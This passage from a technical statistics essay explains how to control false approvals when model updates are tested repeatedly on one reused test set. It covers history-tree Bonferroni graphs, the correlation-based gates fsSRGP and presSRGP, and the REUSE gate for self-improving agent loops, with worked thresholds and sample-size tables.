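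To decide on an update, the gate needs only the current threshold, which with Bonferroni tests depends only on the weights along the path so far. Thresholds that also use the correlation between updates can be higher, but they must not require correlations with updates that nobody has built yet.

### How alpha moves through the tree

In the graph that Feng and colleagues use, an approved update passes alpha only to updates that the developer could submit before or at the next approval. If the gate approves the first of four updates, that update's alpha can go to the second update in history 1, the third in history 10 and the fourth in history 100. It cannot go directly to the third update in history 11, because the gate has already approved the second update in that history, and the second update passes on its own alpha. Each update therefore receives recycled alpha only from the most recently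 approved update, if there is one.

The developer must fix the initial node weights for the whole tree before the first test, and they must sum to at most 1. The developer will see only one branch, so if it could choose the weights later, it might give the fourth update a weight of 1/2 after whichever history occurred. Each choice would look harmless alone, but the eight possible fourth updates would together receive four times alpha.

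The developer doesn't have to set edge weights in advance. An approved update can pass alpha only to updates on one path, the one where the gate keeps refusing. When the developer chooses the weight of an edge, it already knows the weights of the earlier edges from the same update, so it can keep the total at or below 1. The developer can therefore build an update, judge it on development data and only then decide how much alpha to assign to it, as long as it decides before the test. As in any forward-only graph, the gate never has to recalculate these weights.

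As in any graphical procedure, the alpha assigned to a refused update never reaches another test. In the tree, alpha that the developer initially placed on one history is also lost if a different history occurs.

### Four tests with an alpha of 10%

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues gave the first edge leaving an approved update a weight of 0.8 and each later edge 0.8 of what remained. A four-test gate can follow the same pattern. The initial node weights are 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and 0.008 for the four updates on the all-refused path and zero for the other eleven. The last edge from each update gets the remaining weight, so the first update has edges of 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04, a second update has edges of 0.8 and 0.2, and a third has one edge of weight 1.

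The table gives the thresholds for three sets of decisions on the first three updates. For comparison, it includes the thresholds for a fixed list of four updates with the same node and edge weights.

| Updates | First three decisions | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History tree | all approved | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.0512 | 0.0512 |
| History tree | all refused | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.0008 |
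| History tree | refused, approved, refused | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.0128 | 0.0032 |
| Fixed list | all approved | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Fixed list | all refused | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.0008 |
| Fixed list | refused, approved, refused | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| History tree, equal Bonferroni split | any | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

When every update is approved, the second gets 0.8 of the first one's 0.08, which is 0.064. The third gets 0.8 of that, or 0.0512, and sends all of it to the fourth. In the mixed case, the gate refuses the first update, which keeps its 0.08. The second passes at its own initial threshold of 0.016 and sends 0.8 of it, or 0.0128, to the third. The gate refuses the third, so the fourth gets the remaining 0.2 of 0.016, which is 0.0032.

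With these weights, each threshold is 80% of the previous one after an approval and 20% after a refusal. For the last test, the figures are 100% and 25%.

The fixed list has higher thresholds after an approval because an update can add the alpha it receives to its own. For example, the second update on the list starts with 0.016 and receives another 0.064 if the first one passes. In the tree, the 0.016 belongs to the update that the supplier would have submitted after a refusal, so the update it submits after an approval has only the 0.064. If the gate refuses everything, the list and the tree have the same thresholds, so adaptivity doesn't lower this developer's thresholds until its first approval.

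The eight possible fourth updates have thresholds of 0.0512 after three approvals, 0.0128 after two, 0.0032 after one and 0.0008 after none. Two approvals can occur in three orders and so can one, so the total is

$$0.0512+3(0.0128)+3(0.0032)+0.0008=0.1.$$

Suppose all the possible earlier updates are good and all eight possible fourth updates are unacceptable. Even if no sample ever gives two of the eight low enough p-values to pass, the family-wise error rate cannot exceed 10%.

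An equal Bonferroni split of 0.1 among fifteen updates gives each one a threshold of 0.0067. The weighted graph's thresholds are about 8 to 12 times as high as that if every update is approved, but after three refusals its fourth threshold is only about an eighth as high. These weights therefore suit a sequence whose early updates are likely to succeed.

In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with a test set of 800 cases and up to fifteen tests, the graph with Bonferroni thresholds approved 4.5 updates on average, compared with two for an equal Bonferroni split. The developer refitted its model after each new training case, so most updates were improvements. It submitted a refitted model only when it estimated the chance of approval at more than 50%, and that estimate ignored the correction for multiple tests. This selectiveness probably helped, since a developer that submitted weak updates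 early would have left most of its alpha on failed tests, where later tests could not use it.

### Gates that stop early

A fixed-sequence test uses the full 10% threshold for every update, just as it would for a fixed list, even when the developer chooses each update based on earlier decisions. Because the test stops for good at the first refusal, the developer can reach the fourth test only after three approvals. The tree therefore contains only the first update and those that follow histories 1, 11, 111 and so on, which makes $T$ updates for $T$ tests.

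The developer may still respond to its approvals in any way it likes, because only one sequence of responses matters. But after a single refusal, no further update can be approved until the hospital has a new test set. If each update is good and has an 80% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all fifteen pass is only 3.5%.

Renggli and colleagues offer the reverse arrangement, in which the developer can keep using the test set until an update is approved. The developer then reaches a later test only after an unbroken run of refusals, so there are again only $T$ possible updates, and a Bonferroni correction for $T$ tests is enough. This suits a gate with a demanding criterion, such as an accuracy gain of ten percentage points, where the developer expects many refusals before it needs new labels.

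Intermediate rules give an intermediate number of possible updates. For example, a gate that allows one refusal and stops at the second has $t$ possible histories before test $t$, since the refusal may have occurred at any of the $t-1$ earlier tests or not at all. Over fifteen tests, that adds up to 120 possible updates instead of 32,767.

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar count for analysts who want estimates instead of approvals. The analyst guesses each answer and a margin of error in advance, and the guess is then checked against a reserved part of the data and corrected if it is wrong. A confirmed guess adds no new branch, so the statistical correction grows mainly with the number of wrong guesses. An analyst who usually guesses well can therefore ask many questions.

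### How many patients the tree costs

The price of the full correction can be expressed in patients. By the standard formula in *Statistical primer*, the required sample size for detecting a given effect is proportional to the square of a sum of two normal quantiles. For a one-sided test with threshold $c$ and a power of 80%,

$$n\;\propto\;(z_c+z_{0.2})^2,$$

where $z_c$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $c$, and $z_{0.2}$ is 0.84. A single test at 10% has $z_c=1.28$. Correcting for fifteen fixed tests lowers the threshold to 0.67% and raises $z_c$ to 2.47. Correcting equally for all 32,767 possible updates lowers the threshold to about 3 in a million, with $z_c=4.52$. Therefore

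$$\frac{(4.52+0.84)^2}{(1.28+0.84)^2}\approx 6.4
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{(4.52+0.84)^2}{(2.47+0.84)^2}\approx 2.6.$$

The hospital needs about 6.4 times as many patients as for a single test and 2.6 times as many as for fifteen fixed tests. The threshold is more than 2,000 times lower than for the fixed list, but the required sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible updates.

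If an update truly raises AUC by 0.03, and the standard error is 0.02 on 500 patients as before, a single test needs about 1,000 patients for 80% power. The next table gives the totals for longer series, with alpha split equally in each.

| Tests | Fixed list, one test set | History tree, one test set | New patients for every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,700 | 2,400 | 7,000 |
| 15 | 2,400 | 6,400 | 36,700 |
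| 50 | 3,100 | 18,300 | 153,700 |

Using new patients for every test avoids the correction for the whole tree, but 15 tests then require nearly six times as many patients as reusing one test set. Between 15 and 50 tests, each additional test adds about 340 patients to the reused set, compared with more than 3,000 if every test uses new patients.

Renggli and colleagues calculate how many labels a developer needs to run 32 tests of whether a model's accuracy exceeds a set level, with 99.99% reliability. For a margin of error of one percentage point, the developer needs 63,381 labels if it never sees the decisions and 156,956 if it sees them all. Their users generally considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels reasonable for that many tests. At a margin of five points, a developer that sees all the decisions needs only 6,279.

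The 500 patients in the blood-pressure study are far too few for an equal split over the tree. An update with a true gain of 0.03 would have about a 0.1% chance of approval, compared with 16% under a correction for fifteen fixed tests. The gate therefore needs unequal weights and recycling. With the 0.8 pattern and fifteen tests, the last threshold is 0.44% if the gate has approved every earlier update. A test at that level needs about 2,700 patients for 80% power. But after seven refusals in a row, the eighth threshold is about 1 in a million, lower than under the equal split.

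Sun and colleagues show that a cleverer proof could not remove most of this penalty for one broad class of gates, those that compare a standardised gain with cut-offs set in advance. After $P$ approvals in $t$ tests, the squared cut-off must grow roughly in proportion to $P\log(t/P)$, which is close to the logarithm of the number of histories with that many approvals. If the cut-offs stay below this scale by a fixed factor, under certain technical conditions a developer who sees only the gate's decisions can make a false approval almost certain in the long run. The result concerns a worst-case developer, so it does not imply that an ordinary supplier would do the same damage.

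### Where the premises can fail

A hospital can violate the independence of the test set without noticing, because some patients are admitted more than once. If one of a patient's admissions is in the test set and a later one is in the training data, an update may have learned about that patient, and its result will look too good. The supplier should therefore separate the data by patient. Tuning the original model on the test set would also violate independence, but it would tend to inflate that model's score and make the gate more likely to refuse good updates.

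Other kinds of dependence are harmless. An approved model may change how doctors treat patients, which changes the data that the developer uses for its next update. The test set then influences development only through the approval, which the history tree already accounts for. The developer may also know every threshold, since the thresholds follow from the weights and earlier decisions.

The count is too low if the gate reveals anything about a test beyond approval or refusal. If the gate could give a third answer, such as "narrowly refused", each test would have three possible results, and the tree for fifteen tests would grow from 32,767 updates to more than seven million.

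The correction also relies on p-values being valid at very small thresholds. Feng and colleagues calculate theirs from a normal approximation for the AUC, which may be accurate enough at 10% but wrong by a large factor at 3 in a million. When each case has a pass or fail result, Sun and colleagues avoid the approximation with an exact sign test, which uses only the cases where the two models get different results. If the update is no better than its comparator, each of these cases favours the update with a probability of at most one half, so $k$ wins and no losses give a p-value of $2^{-k}$. With no losses, an update would need at least four wins to pass a single test at 10%, eight with a correction for fifteen fixed tests, and 19 with an equal split over the tree.

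The requirement to fix $T$ is not strict. A developer can stop early without affecting the guarantee, although any unused alpha is wasted. It can also add a test if the most recently approved update has unused edge weight, because the decision to continue depends only on the approval history and the total alpha does not increase. If earlier edges have used all of that weight, the next threshold is zero. A developer that expects to continue indefinitely should spread its weights over an infinite sequence of tests from the start. Closed testing permits this, and *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) gives a version of the proof for infinitely many hypotheses.

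## Using the similarity between updates to approve more of them

A Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when updates are similar, because their false approvals tend to occur on the same samples of patients. Feng and colleagues designed two further gates that calculate this overlap and use it to raise the significance thresholds. One uses the updates it has just refused, and the other uses a series of models the developer declares in advance.

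### Why successive results move together

Some patients are easy to classify and others are hard, whichever version of the model is in use, so the versions' scores are positively correlated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software agents that both succeed on easy tasks and fail on hard ones. Subtracting the scores case by case removes this shared difficulty and makes the comparison more precise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of two language models that each solve about half of 164 programming problems. The standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points if the analyst treats the scores as unrelated, and about 4 if they are compared problem by problem.

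The gate that Sun and colleagues built for pass-or-fail tasks can detect smaller gains when an update and its comparator get the same result on more tasks. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is proportional to the square root of the share of tasks on which their results differ. If that share falls from 20% to 5%, the gate can reliably detect a gain half as large.

This concerns the precision of a single test. Feng and colleagues also use the correlation between one test and the next. Let $r$ be the correlation between each update's score and the original model's score over repeated samples of patients, and let $s$ be the correlation between the scores of the two updates. If all three scores vary equally, the correlation between the two estimated gains is

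$$\frac{1+s-2r}{2(1-r)}.$$

If the two updates resemble each other only as much as they resemble the original, then $s=r$ and the correlation between their gains is 1/2, because both gains are calculated by subtracting the original's score. Two retrained versions usually resemble each other more than they resemble the original. With $r=0.9$ and $s=0.98$, the correlation between the gains is 0.9.

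Language models complicate this because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that in comparisons between two models, this random variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Generating new random answers for each update would lower the correlation between successive tests. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the problem but requires more computing.

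### What a Bonferroni correction wastes

A Bonferroni correction is only slightly conservative when test results are independent. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulates 100 harmful candidates with independent test results. Testing each candidate at the 5% level without a correction led to a harmful release in 97.5% of runs. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 3.0%, not far below the 5% limit. The simulation leaves out the dependence between similar neural networks, which would make the correction more conservative.

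To see how a gate can recover the waste, take two useless updates and an alpha of 0.10, with 0.05 for each. The first has a threshold of 0.05. The developer submits the second only if the gate refuses the first, so a false approval of the second adds to the error rate only in samples where the first fails. The second threshold, $c_2$, can therefore be as high as the value that satisfies

$$P(p_1>0.05 \text{ and } p_2\le c_2)=0.05.$$

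If the results are independent, the left-hand side is $0.95\,c_2$, so the second threshold is 0.0526. If they are identical, the left-hand side is $c_2-0.05$, so the threshold is 0.10. This table gives thresholds for cases in between, assuming normally distributed results.

| Correlation between the two results | Second threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 |
| 0.8 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.092 |
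| 1 | 0.100 |

The higher threshold helps the second update less than it seems to, because that update is tested on the same patients on whom a very similar model has just failed. If the first update has a p-value of 0.08, the gate refuses it and then approves an exact copy of it. The two tests together amount to one test at 10%, which the alpha allows, even though the outcome seems absurd.

### Raising thresholds during a run of refusals

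*Weighted multiple testing correction for correlated tests* (Xie, 2011) describes an existing test of this kind from clinical trials, Huque and Alosh's flexible fixed-sequence test, which extends Wiens's fallback test to account for the correlation between endpoints. A history tree is harder to handle because most of its updates never exist, so nobody can calculate their correlations.

Feng and colleagues avoid this by dividing the tree into groups. Each group contains the updates that the developer would submit after a given approval if the gate kept refusing them, which are also the updates that can receive alpha from the approved one. The first group contains the updates submitted before any approval. When the gate reaches an update, the developer has already built all the earlier members of its group, so the gate can calculate how their results are correlated. It still uses the union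 bound between groups. The researchers call this gate fsSRGP, for sequentially rejective graphical procedure with fixed-sequence tests.

Number the updates in a group 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $w_j$ be the current node weight of update $j$. For one-sided tests with normally distributed results and non-negative correlations, the threshold $c_j$ is the solution of

$$P\big(p_1>c_1,\;\dots,\;p_{j-1}>c_{j-1},\;p_j\le c_j\big)=w_j\,\alpha,$$

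calculated as if every update in the group were exactly on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. In words, the chance that the group's first false approval happens at update $j$ equals the alpha allotted to that update. Feng and colleagues also give a longer formula for other patterns of correlation.

Non-negative correlations are plausible within a group because the comparator stays the same until the next approval. They are less plausible across an approval if the gate compares each update with the last approved model, because the approved model's score is then added in one gain and subtracted in the next. If the scores of all three models are equally correlated, the correlation between those two gains is −1/2.

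The effect can be large when the weights are unequal. In the earlier four-test gate with an alpha of 10%, the first two updates on the all-refused path had thresholds of 0.08 and 0.016. fsSRGP raises the second threshold to 0.062 if the two updates' results have a correlation of 0.9, but only to 0.017 if they are independent. If the gate approves the second update, it hands on only the allotted 0.016, because the extra came from that update's overlap with the first.

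The first update in each group gets no increase in its threshold because no refusal comes before it. A developer whose updates all pass therefore has the same thresholds as under the Bonferroni graph. Xie criticises Huque and Alosh's test because it likewise cannot raise the threshold of the first endpoint, which is usually the most important.

### Why the error rate stays under control

Feng and colleagues state as a theorem that fsSRGP controls the family-wise error rate for adaptively chosen updates. In their proof, they use closed testing and argue that the raised thresholds satisfy the monotonicity condition. That argument has a gap, because in the two-update example with identical results, the second update's threshold falls from 0.10 to 0.05 if the first update leaves the group. The threshold falls because an approved update sends its alpha to a different group.

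For one-sided normal tests, a direct argument gives the same guarantee. Improving an acceptable update lowers the chance that the first approval in a group goes to an unacceptable one, because the gate becomes more likely to approve the improved update first. Making an unacceptable update worse also lowers this chance. The chance is therefore greatest when every update is exactly on the boundary, where each unacceptable update $j$ contributes exactly $w_j\alpha$.

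The family-wise error rate is at most the sum of these contributions over all the groups that the gate can reach without an earlier false approval. Each correctly approved update has passed on no more than its own weight, so the weights of the unacceptable updates add up to at most 1, and the sum is at most alpha.

### Declaring a hypothetical series of updates

The other gate, presSRGP, can raise the threshold even for the first update. Before testing starts, the developer specifies exactly how a series of hypothetical updates would be produced, including the stream of training data, the number of training cases and the method of choosing the model's settings. For the blood-pressure model, the procedure might be to refit the same type of model after every 20 new admissions. The developer can still submit a different update.

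The gate uses the declared models only to adjust the thresholds. It runs them on the test patients but never approves or releases them. It keeps their results secret because reporting anything about them would add branches to the history tree.

All the updates a developer might submit at a given test probably resemble the model declared for that test. If the sample of patients makes one of these updates look much better than it is, it will usually make the declared model look too good as well. The gate sets aside some alpha for samples in which the declared model's score is far too optimistic. In the remaining samples, a useless update that resembles the declared model is unlikely to look good, so the gate can use a higher significance threshold for the update, which makes approval easier.

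For declared model $t$, let $\xi_t$ be its estimated AUC gain over the original model minus its true gain, and let $v_t$ be its node weight. The gate first finds a cut-off $z_t$, the smallest value of $z$ for which

$$P\big(\xi_1<z_1,\;\dots,\;\xi_{t-1}<z_{t-1},\;\xi_t\ge z\big)\le v_t\,\alpha.$$

The threshold for the update that follows history $a$ is then the largest value of $c$ for which

$$P\big(\xi_1<z_1,\;\dots,\;\xi_t<z_t,\;p_a\le c\big)\le w_a\,\alpha$$

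if that update is unacceptable. Feng and colleagues print the inequalities for $\xi$ the other way round, which suits a loss, where an estimate that is too low is the optimistic one. For the AUC, they have to run as shown here. The printed version would still control the error rate, but it would set alpha aside for samples in which the declared model looks worse than it is, and the thresholds would hardly rise.

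Nobody can observe $\xi_t$, because the declared model's true gain is unknown. But the gate needs only the probabilities, which follow from how the results vary together.

The saving in alpha comes from the branches of the tree. Suppose four possible third updates have 0.01 of alpha each, and their declared model has 0.05. If all four were identical to the declared model, each could have a threshold of 0.06, using 0.09 of alpha in total. A Bonferroni correction would need 0.24 to give four updates that threshold. If the updates' results had a correlation of 0.9 with those of the declared model, each threshold would be about 0.036. When the developer stays close to the declared procedure, Feng and colleagues expect the correction to grow roughly with the number of tests rather than the number of possible updates.

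A poor declaration reduces power. If the four updates turned out to be unrelated to the declared model, each would have a threshold of only 0.0105. Without a declared model, the gate could have divided the same 0.09 equally, giving each update 0.0225.

A second theorem gives the error guarantee for presSRGP. Any false approval happens either in a sample where a declared model has reached its cut-off or in one where none has done so by that test. The union bound therefore gives

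$$\text{FWER}\le\alpha\Big(\sum_t v_t+\sum_a w_a\Big)\le\alpha,$$

where the second sum covers the unacceptable updates. The declared models never leave the graph, so this gate does not have the monotonicity problem of fsSRGP.

### How many more updates the gates approve

The main evidence on power is the earlier simulation with 800 test cases, in which the developer kept refitting its model.

| Gate | How it raises thresholds | Average number of approvals |
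|---|---|---|
| Equal Bonferroni split over the tree | – | 2 |
| Bonferroni graph | recycling | 4.5 |
| fsSRGP | recycling and correlation with refused updates | 5 |
| presSRGP | recycling and correlation with declared models | 5.5 |

The last model approved by presSRGP had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 under the equal Bonferroni split. The required gain rose with each approval, so the additional approvals also established a larger improvement over the original model.

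Most of the increase came from the Bonferroni graph, which doesn't use correlation. With its unequal weights and recycling, it approved 2.5 more updates than the equal split. Using similarity added another 0.5 approvals with fsSRGP or 1 with presSRGP. A developer who found the correlation calculations too complicated could use the Bonferroni graph and keep most of the benefit.

The simulation also suited presSRGP. The declared procedure refitted the same type of model to the same stream of data as the developer did, and it chose which versions to declare by a similar rule, except that the required gain rose by 0.0025 at every test. The submitted updates were therefore likely to be close to the declared ones. A developer who switched to a new kind of model halfway through would probably benefit less from presSRGP.

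In the blood-pressure study, Feng and colleagues repeated the whole process 40 times with records from a large database of admissions. The model was a gradient-boosted tree, which combines many small decision trees. It predicted whether average arterial pressure would fall below 65 mmHg over a five-minute period.

The gate checked the study's two acceptance criteria with three tests in turn: whether the average predicted risk was too low, whether it was too high, and the AUC gain. Feng and colleagues divided each update's alpha among the three tests, although this is unnecessary when an update must pass all of them.

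The gates ranked as they did in the simulation, with presSRGP first and fsSRGP second, but the differences were smaller. The researchers attribute this to the pace of improvement, which was rapid at first and then slowed. An early update with a large gain can pass even at a strict threshold. Later updates add little while the required gain keeps rising, so a somewhat looser threshold rarely changes the decision. The choice of gate matters most when the updates' gains are close to the smallest gain the test set can detect.

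In *Type I error control and interim monitoring for co-primary hypotheses*, Hu, Babiker and colleagues (2025) calculate how much accounting for correlation helps in a clinical trial of an antibody treatment for COVID-19. The trial tests the effect in all patients and in a subgroup expected to include 80% of them. Accounting for the correlation between the two tests raises the threshold for each from 0.025 to 0.0347. They calculated that this approach would reduce the required number of patients by 11.1% if the correlation were 0.95 and by 4.5% if it were 0.71, with little benefit at lower correlations. These figures are for two tests with equal shares of alpha, and the gain can be greater in a long series with unequal shares.

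### How reliable the higher thresholds are

A Bonferroni threshold is safe whatever the correlation between the updates' results, but the raised thresholds are reliable only if that correlation is estimated well. Feng and colleagues approximate the error in an estimated AUC as an average of contributions from individual patients. The gate uses the test set to estimate the correlation between two updates' contributions, and from that derives the correlation between their results. Each estimated AUC is approximately normally distributed in large samples, and the gate assumes that all the results in a group are approximately jointly normal.

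Overestimating the correlation makes the gate too lenient. In the four-test example, the second threshold rose from 0.016 to 0.062 at a correlation of 0.9. If the true correlation were 0.8, the chance of a false approval at that test would be about 2.5% instead of the allotted 1.6%.

The relative error grows when the allotted alpha is very small. Suppose the first update in a group has nearly all of a 10% alpha and the next has one in a million. At a correlation of 0.9, the second threshold is about 0.002, or 2,000 times its allotted alpha. If the true correlation were 0.8, the chance of a false approval there would be about 50 in a million. One such error hardly matters, but in the worst case the errors add up across all the possible updates in a history tree. The normal approximation is also inaccurate at very small thresholds, which adds further error.

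Estimating the correlation from the test data also departs from the theorems, which assume the joint distribution is known. Hu and colleagues estimated it from each simulated trial's own data, and the error rate was still about the intended 5% in 10,000 repetitions per scenario. This is reassuring for two tests with thresholds near 0.03 and several hundred patients. The statisticians warn that the method may not suit samples too small for the normal approximation. In the simulation where the developer tried to overfit, fsSRGP and presSRGP kept the error rate near 10% with only 100 test cases, but that simulation covered only one kind of developer and one kind of model.

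*Asymptotic online FWER control for dependent test statistics* (Jankovic, Fischer and Brannath, 2026) develops online procedures for tests that may share some or all of their data. The procedures resample the data to judge whether each null hypothesis is likely to be false, and if so they make more alpha available for later tests. They do not use the correlation between tests. They also rely on large samples, because they control the family-wise error rate in the limit as the sample grows. The proof assumes that p-values are valid in large samples, an assumption that can fail if a developer chooses an update in response to earlier decisions on the same patients.

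The exact sign test used by Sun and colleagues needs neither a normal approximation nor an estimated correlation. But it ignores the correlation between successive tests, so the gate must correct for every history as if the updates were unrelated. When the test set is small and the thresholds are very low, an exact test may matter more than the extra approvals fsSRGP offers.

With presSRGP, the developer also has to train models that nobody will use. A series of 15 tests needs up to 15 declared models in addition to the submitted ones. Refitting a logistic regression takes seconds, but for a large neural network the declared series could roughly double the training compute. The developer has to keep following the declared procedure even after finding a better one, because changing it in response to the gate's decisions would make the declared models depend on the test patients. Someone else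 should run the declared models on the test set so that the developer doesn't see their results.

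## Several candidates per round and no fixed last round

The gates described so far test one update at a time, and most require the number of tests in advance. Neither condition holds for a self-improving AI agent. In each round, it proposes several changes to its own prompts, code or tools, keeps the version that scores best on a benchmark, and starts the next round from there. The loop has no natural end. The benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks, so it acts as a reused test set. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as self-improving. Only 60% of them reported results on tasks that had played no part in selecting the changes.

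Sun and colleagues built a gate called REUSE for such loops. In each round the agent submits $K$ alternative updates to the version in use, and the gate approves at most one. Like the history tree, REUSE assumes that the test set is independent and that the agent sees only the gate's decisions. The agent learns slightly more from each decision than it does with the history tree, because the decision also identifies the winning candidate.

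### How REUSE divides alpha

On pass-or-fail tasks, REUSE compares each candidate with the last approved version using the exact sign test described earlier. Let $M$ be the number of tasks on which the two versions get different results, and $n_+$ the number of those that the candidate passes. The p-value is

$$P\big(\text{Bin}(M,\tfrac12)\ge n_+\big),$$

the probability of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin. For tasks with partial credit, Sun and colleagues replace it with a confidence bound on the average gain. Neither version suits the blood-pressure model's AUC, which compares pairs of patients instead of scoring each patient separately.

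Suppose the gate has approved $p$ updates before round $t$ (here $p$ is a count, not a p-value). Those approvals could have fallen in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates. Write $h_{t,p}=\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ for the resulting number of possible histories, each followed by $K$ new candidates. REUSE gives every one of these candidates the same share of alpha:

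$$\delta_{t,p}=\alpha\times\frac{w_t\times v_p}{K\times h_{t,p}}.$$

The weights $w_t$ divide alpha among the rounds, and the weights $v_p$ divide each round's part among the possible numbers of approvals. Sun and colleagues use

$$w_t=\frac{1}{t(t+1)},\qquad v_p=\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

Both series begin 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and add up to 1 only if they continue forever. The gate therefore always has some alpha left, and nobody has to decide in advance which round will be the last.

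Adding up the shares of all candidates in all histories cancels the denominator:

$$\sum_{t\ge1}\sum_{p<t}K\,h_{t,p}\,\delta_{t,p}=\alpha\sum_{t\ge1}\sum_{p<t}w_t\,v_p\le\alpha.$$

The union bound then limits the family-wise error rate to alpha. If several candidates pass in one round, the gate approves the one with the largest observed gain. This choice needs no further correction because the sum already covers all $K$ candidates.

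With an alpha of 0.05 and one candidate per round, the share in round 1 is $0.05\times1/2\times1/2=0.0125$. The shares in round 4 depend on how many of the first three updates the gate approved.

| Approvals in the first three rounds | Possible histories | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.00014 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.00007 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.000125 |

These eight shares add up to 0.002, although $w_4$ allots 0.0025 to the round. The other 0.0005 is reserved for histories with four or more approvals in three rounds, which cannot occur. Over an endless series of rounds, just over a third of alpha is reserved for impossible histories, so REUSE with an alpha of 5% limits the error rate to 3.2%. Multiplying every share in round $t$ by $(t+1)/t$ would recover the unused alpha and double the share in round 1.

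REUSE groups histories by their number of approvals, so it keeps a larger share after repeated refusals than the 0.8 pattern described earlier. With an alpha of 10% and one candidate per round, its share after seven refusals is 0.0007, compared with about 0.000001 under the 0.8 pattern. After seven approvals, REUSE has the smaller share, at 0.00002 compared with 0.017.

### How large a gain the gate can detect

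REUSE normally spends half of each share on the approval test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. If the two versions get different results on a fraction $d$ of tasks, and the test set has $n$ tasks, the smallest gain that the gate can reliably detect is about

$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

One example is round 4 after one approval, with one candidate per round, an alpha of 0.05, and 2,000 tasks, 10% of which have different results. The formula gives a gain of 3.1 percentage points. If the versions differ on exactly 200 tasks, the candidate must do better on at least 128 of them to pass, which is an observed gain of 2.8 points. An update with a true gain of 3.1 points passes about 70% of the time.

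The next table applies the formula to other situations, still with different results on 10% of tasks.

| Situation | 2,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, one candidate | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| Round 4 after one approval, one candidate | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Round 4 after one approval, eight candidates | 3.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Round 6 after five approvals, one candidate | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
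| Round 200 after five approvals, eight candidates | 7.2 points | 3.2 points |

Testing eight candidates instead of one makes little difference in an early round. In a long run the penalty is severe, because the 194 refusals could have fallen in billions of different patterns and each approval multiplies the number of possible histories by eight. An agent can avoid most of this penalty by choosing its best candidate on separate development data and submitting only that one. Then $K$ is 1, and only rounds in which the gate used the test set count.

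### Adding recycling to REUSE

REUSE does not recycle alpha, although its premises would allow it. The shares $\delta_{t,p}$ divided by alpha add up to at most 1, so they are valid node weights for a history tree, and the sign test gives valid p-values. The Bonferroni graph of Feng and colleagues can therefore start with the same weights and move alpha along edges after each approval. Sun and colleagues do not combine the two methods, but the effect is easy to calculate.

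Take an alpha of 0.05 and one candidate per round, and spend the whole of each share on the approval test. The threshold in round 1 is 0.0125. Without recycling, the threshold in round 2 after an approval is $0.05/36$, or 0.0014. If the approved update passes on 80% of its share, the threshold becomes

$$0.0014+0.8\times0.0125=0.0114.$$

The table continues the calculation to round 4, using the edge weights of the 0.8 pattern.

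| First three decisions | Gate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approved | REUSE | 0.0125 | 0.0014 | 0.00035 | 0.000125 |
| All approved | with recycling | 0.0125 | 0.0114 | 0.0095 | 0.0077 |
| Approved, refused, refused | REUSE | 0.0125 | 0.0014 | 0.00035 | 0.00014 |
| Approved, refused, refused | with recycling | 0.0125 | 0.0114 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
| All refused | either | 0.0125 | 0.0042 | 0.0021 | 0.00125 |

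If every round approves an update, recycling raises the threshold about sixtyfold by round 4. The gate then needs only a little over half as many test cases to detect the same gain with 80% power as it would without recycling. Recycling never lowers a threshold here, because every update keeps its original share of alpha and can only receive more. With eight candidates per round, the procedure splits the approved update's alpha among the next eight, but the threshold in round 2 still rises by the same factor of about eight.

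Recycling is most useful to an agent whose submissions usually pass. In the simulations of *Online control of the familywise error rate*, recycling helped noticeably when good hypotheses were clustered at the start of the series, but added almost no power when they were spread evenly through it.

### The lower bound on total improvement

REUSE also gives the operator a lower bound on how much the system has improved since the loop began. At each approval, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the new version's gain over the previous one and adds it to a running total if it is positive. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every approval is correct and the true improvement is never below the running total. The operator has to keep the total from the agent because it reveals more about the test set than the approval decision does.

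Recycling cannot use the half of alpha that protects these bounds. After an update is approved, the alpha for its approval test can be reused for other tests, because approving a good update is not an error. The confidence bound for a good update can still be wrong, so the alpha behind it is still needed after approval. For example, if the true gain is two points and the bound is three, the running total may be too high even though the approval was correct.

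Trial statisticians face the same conflict. Brannath, Kluge and Scharpenberg (2024), in *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals for graphical test procedures*, explain that when confidence bounds have to agree exactly with a recycling test, the bound for each rejected hypothesis stays at zero unless the test rejects every hypothesis. A bound of zero means only that the effect is positive, however large the observed effect. The gate can never have approved every update in an endless series, so the bounds for the updates it does approve would stay at zero.

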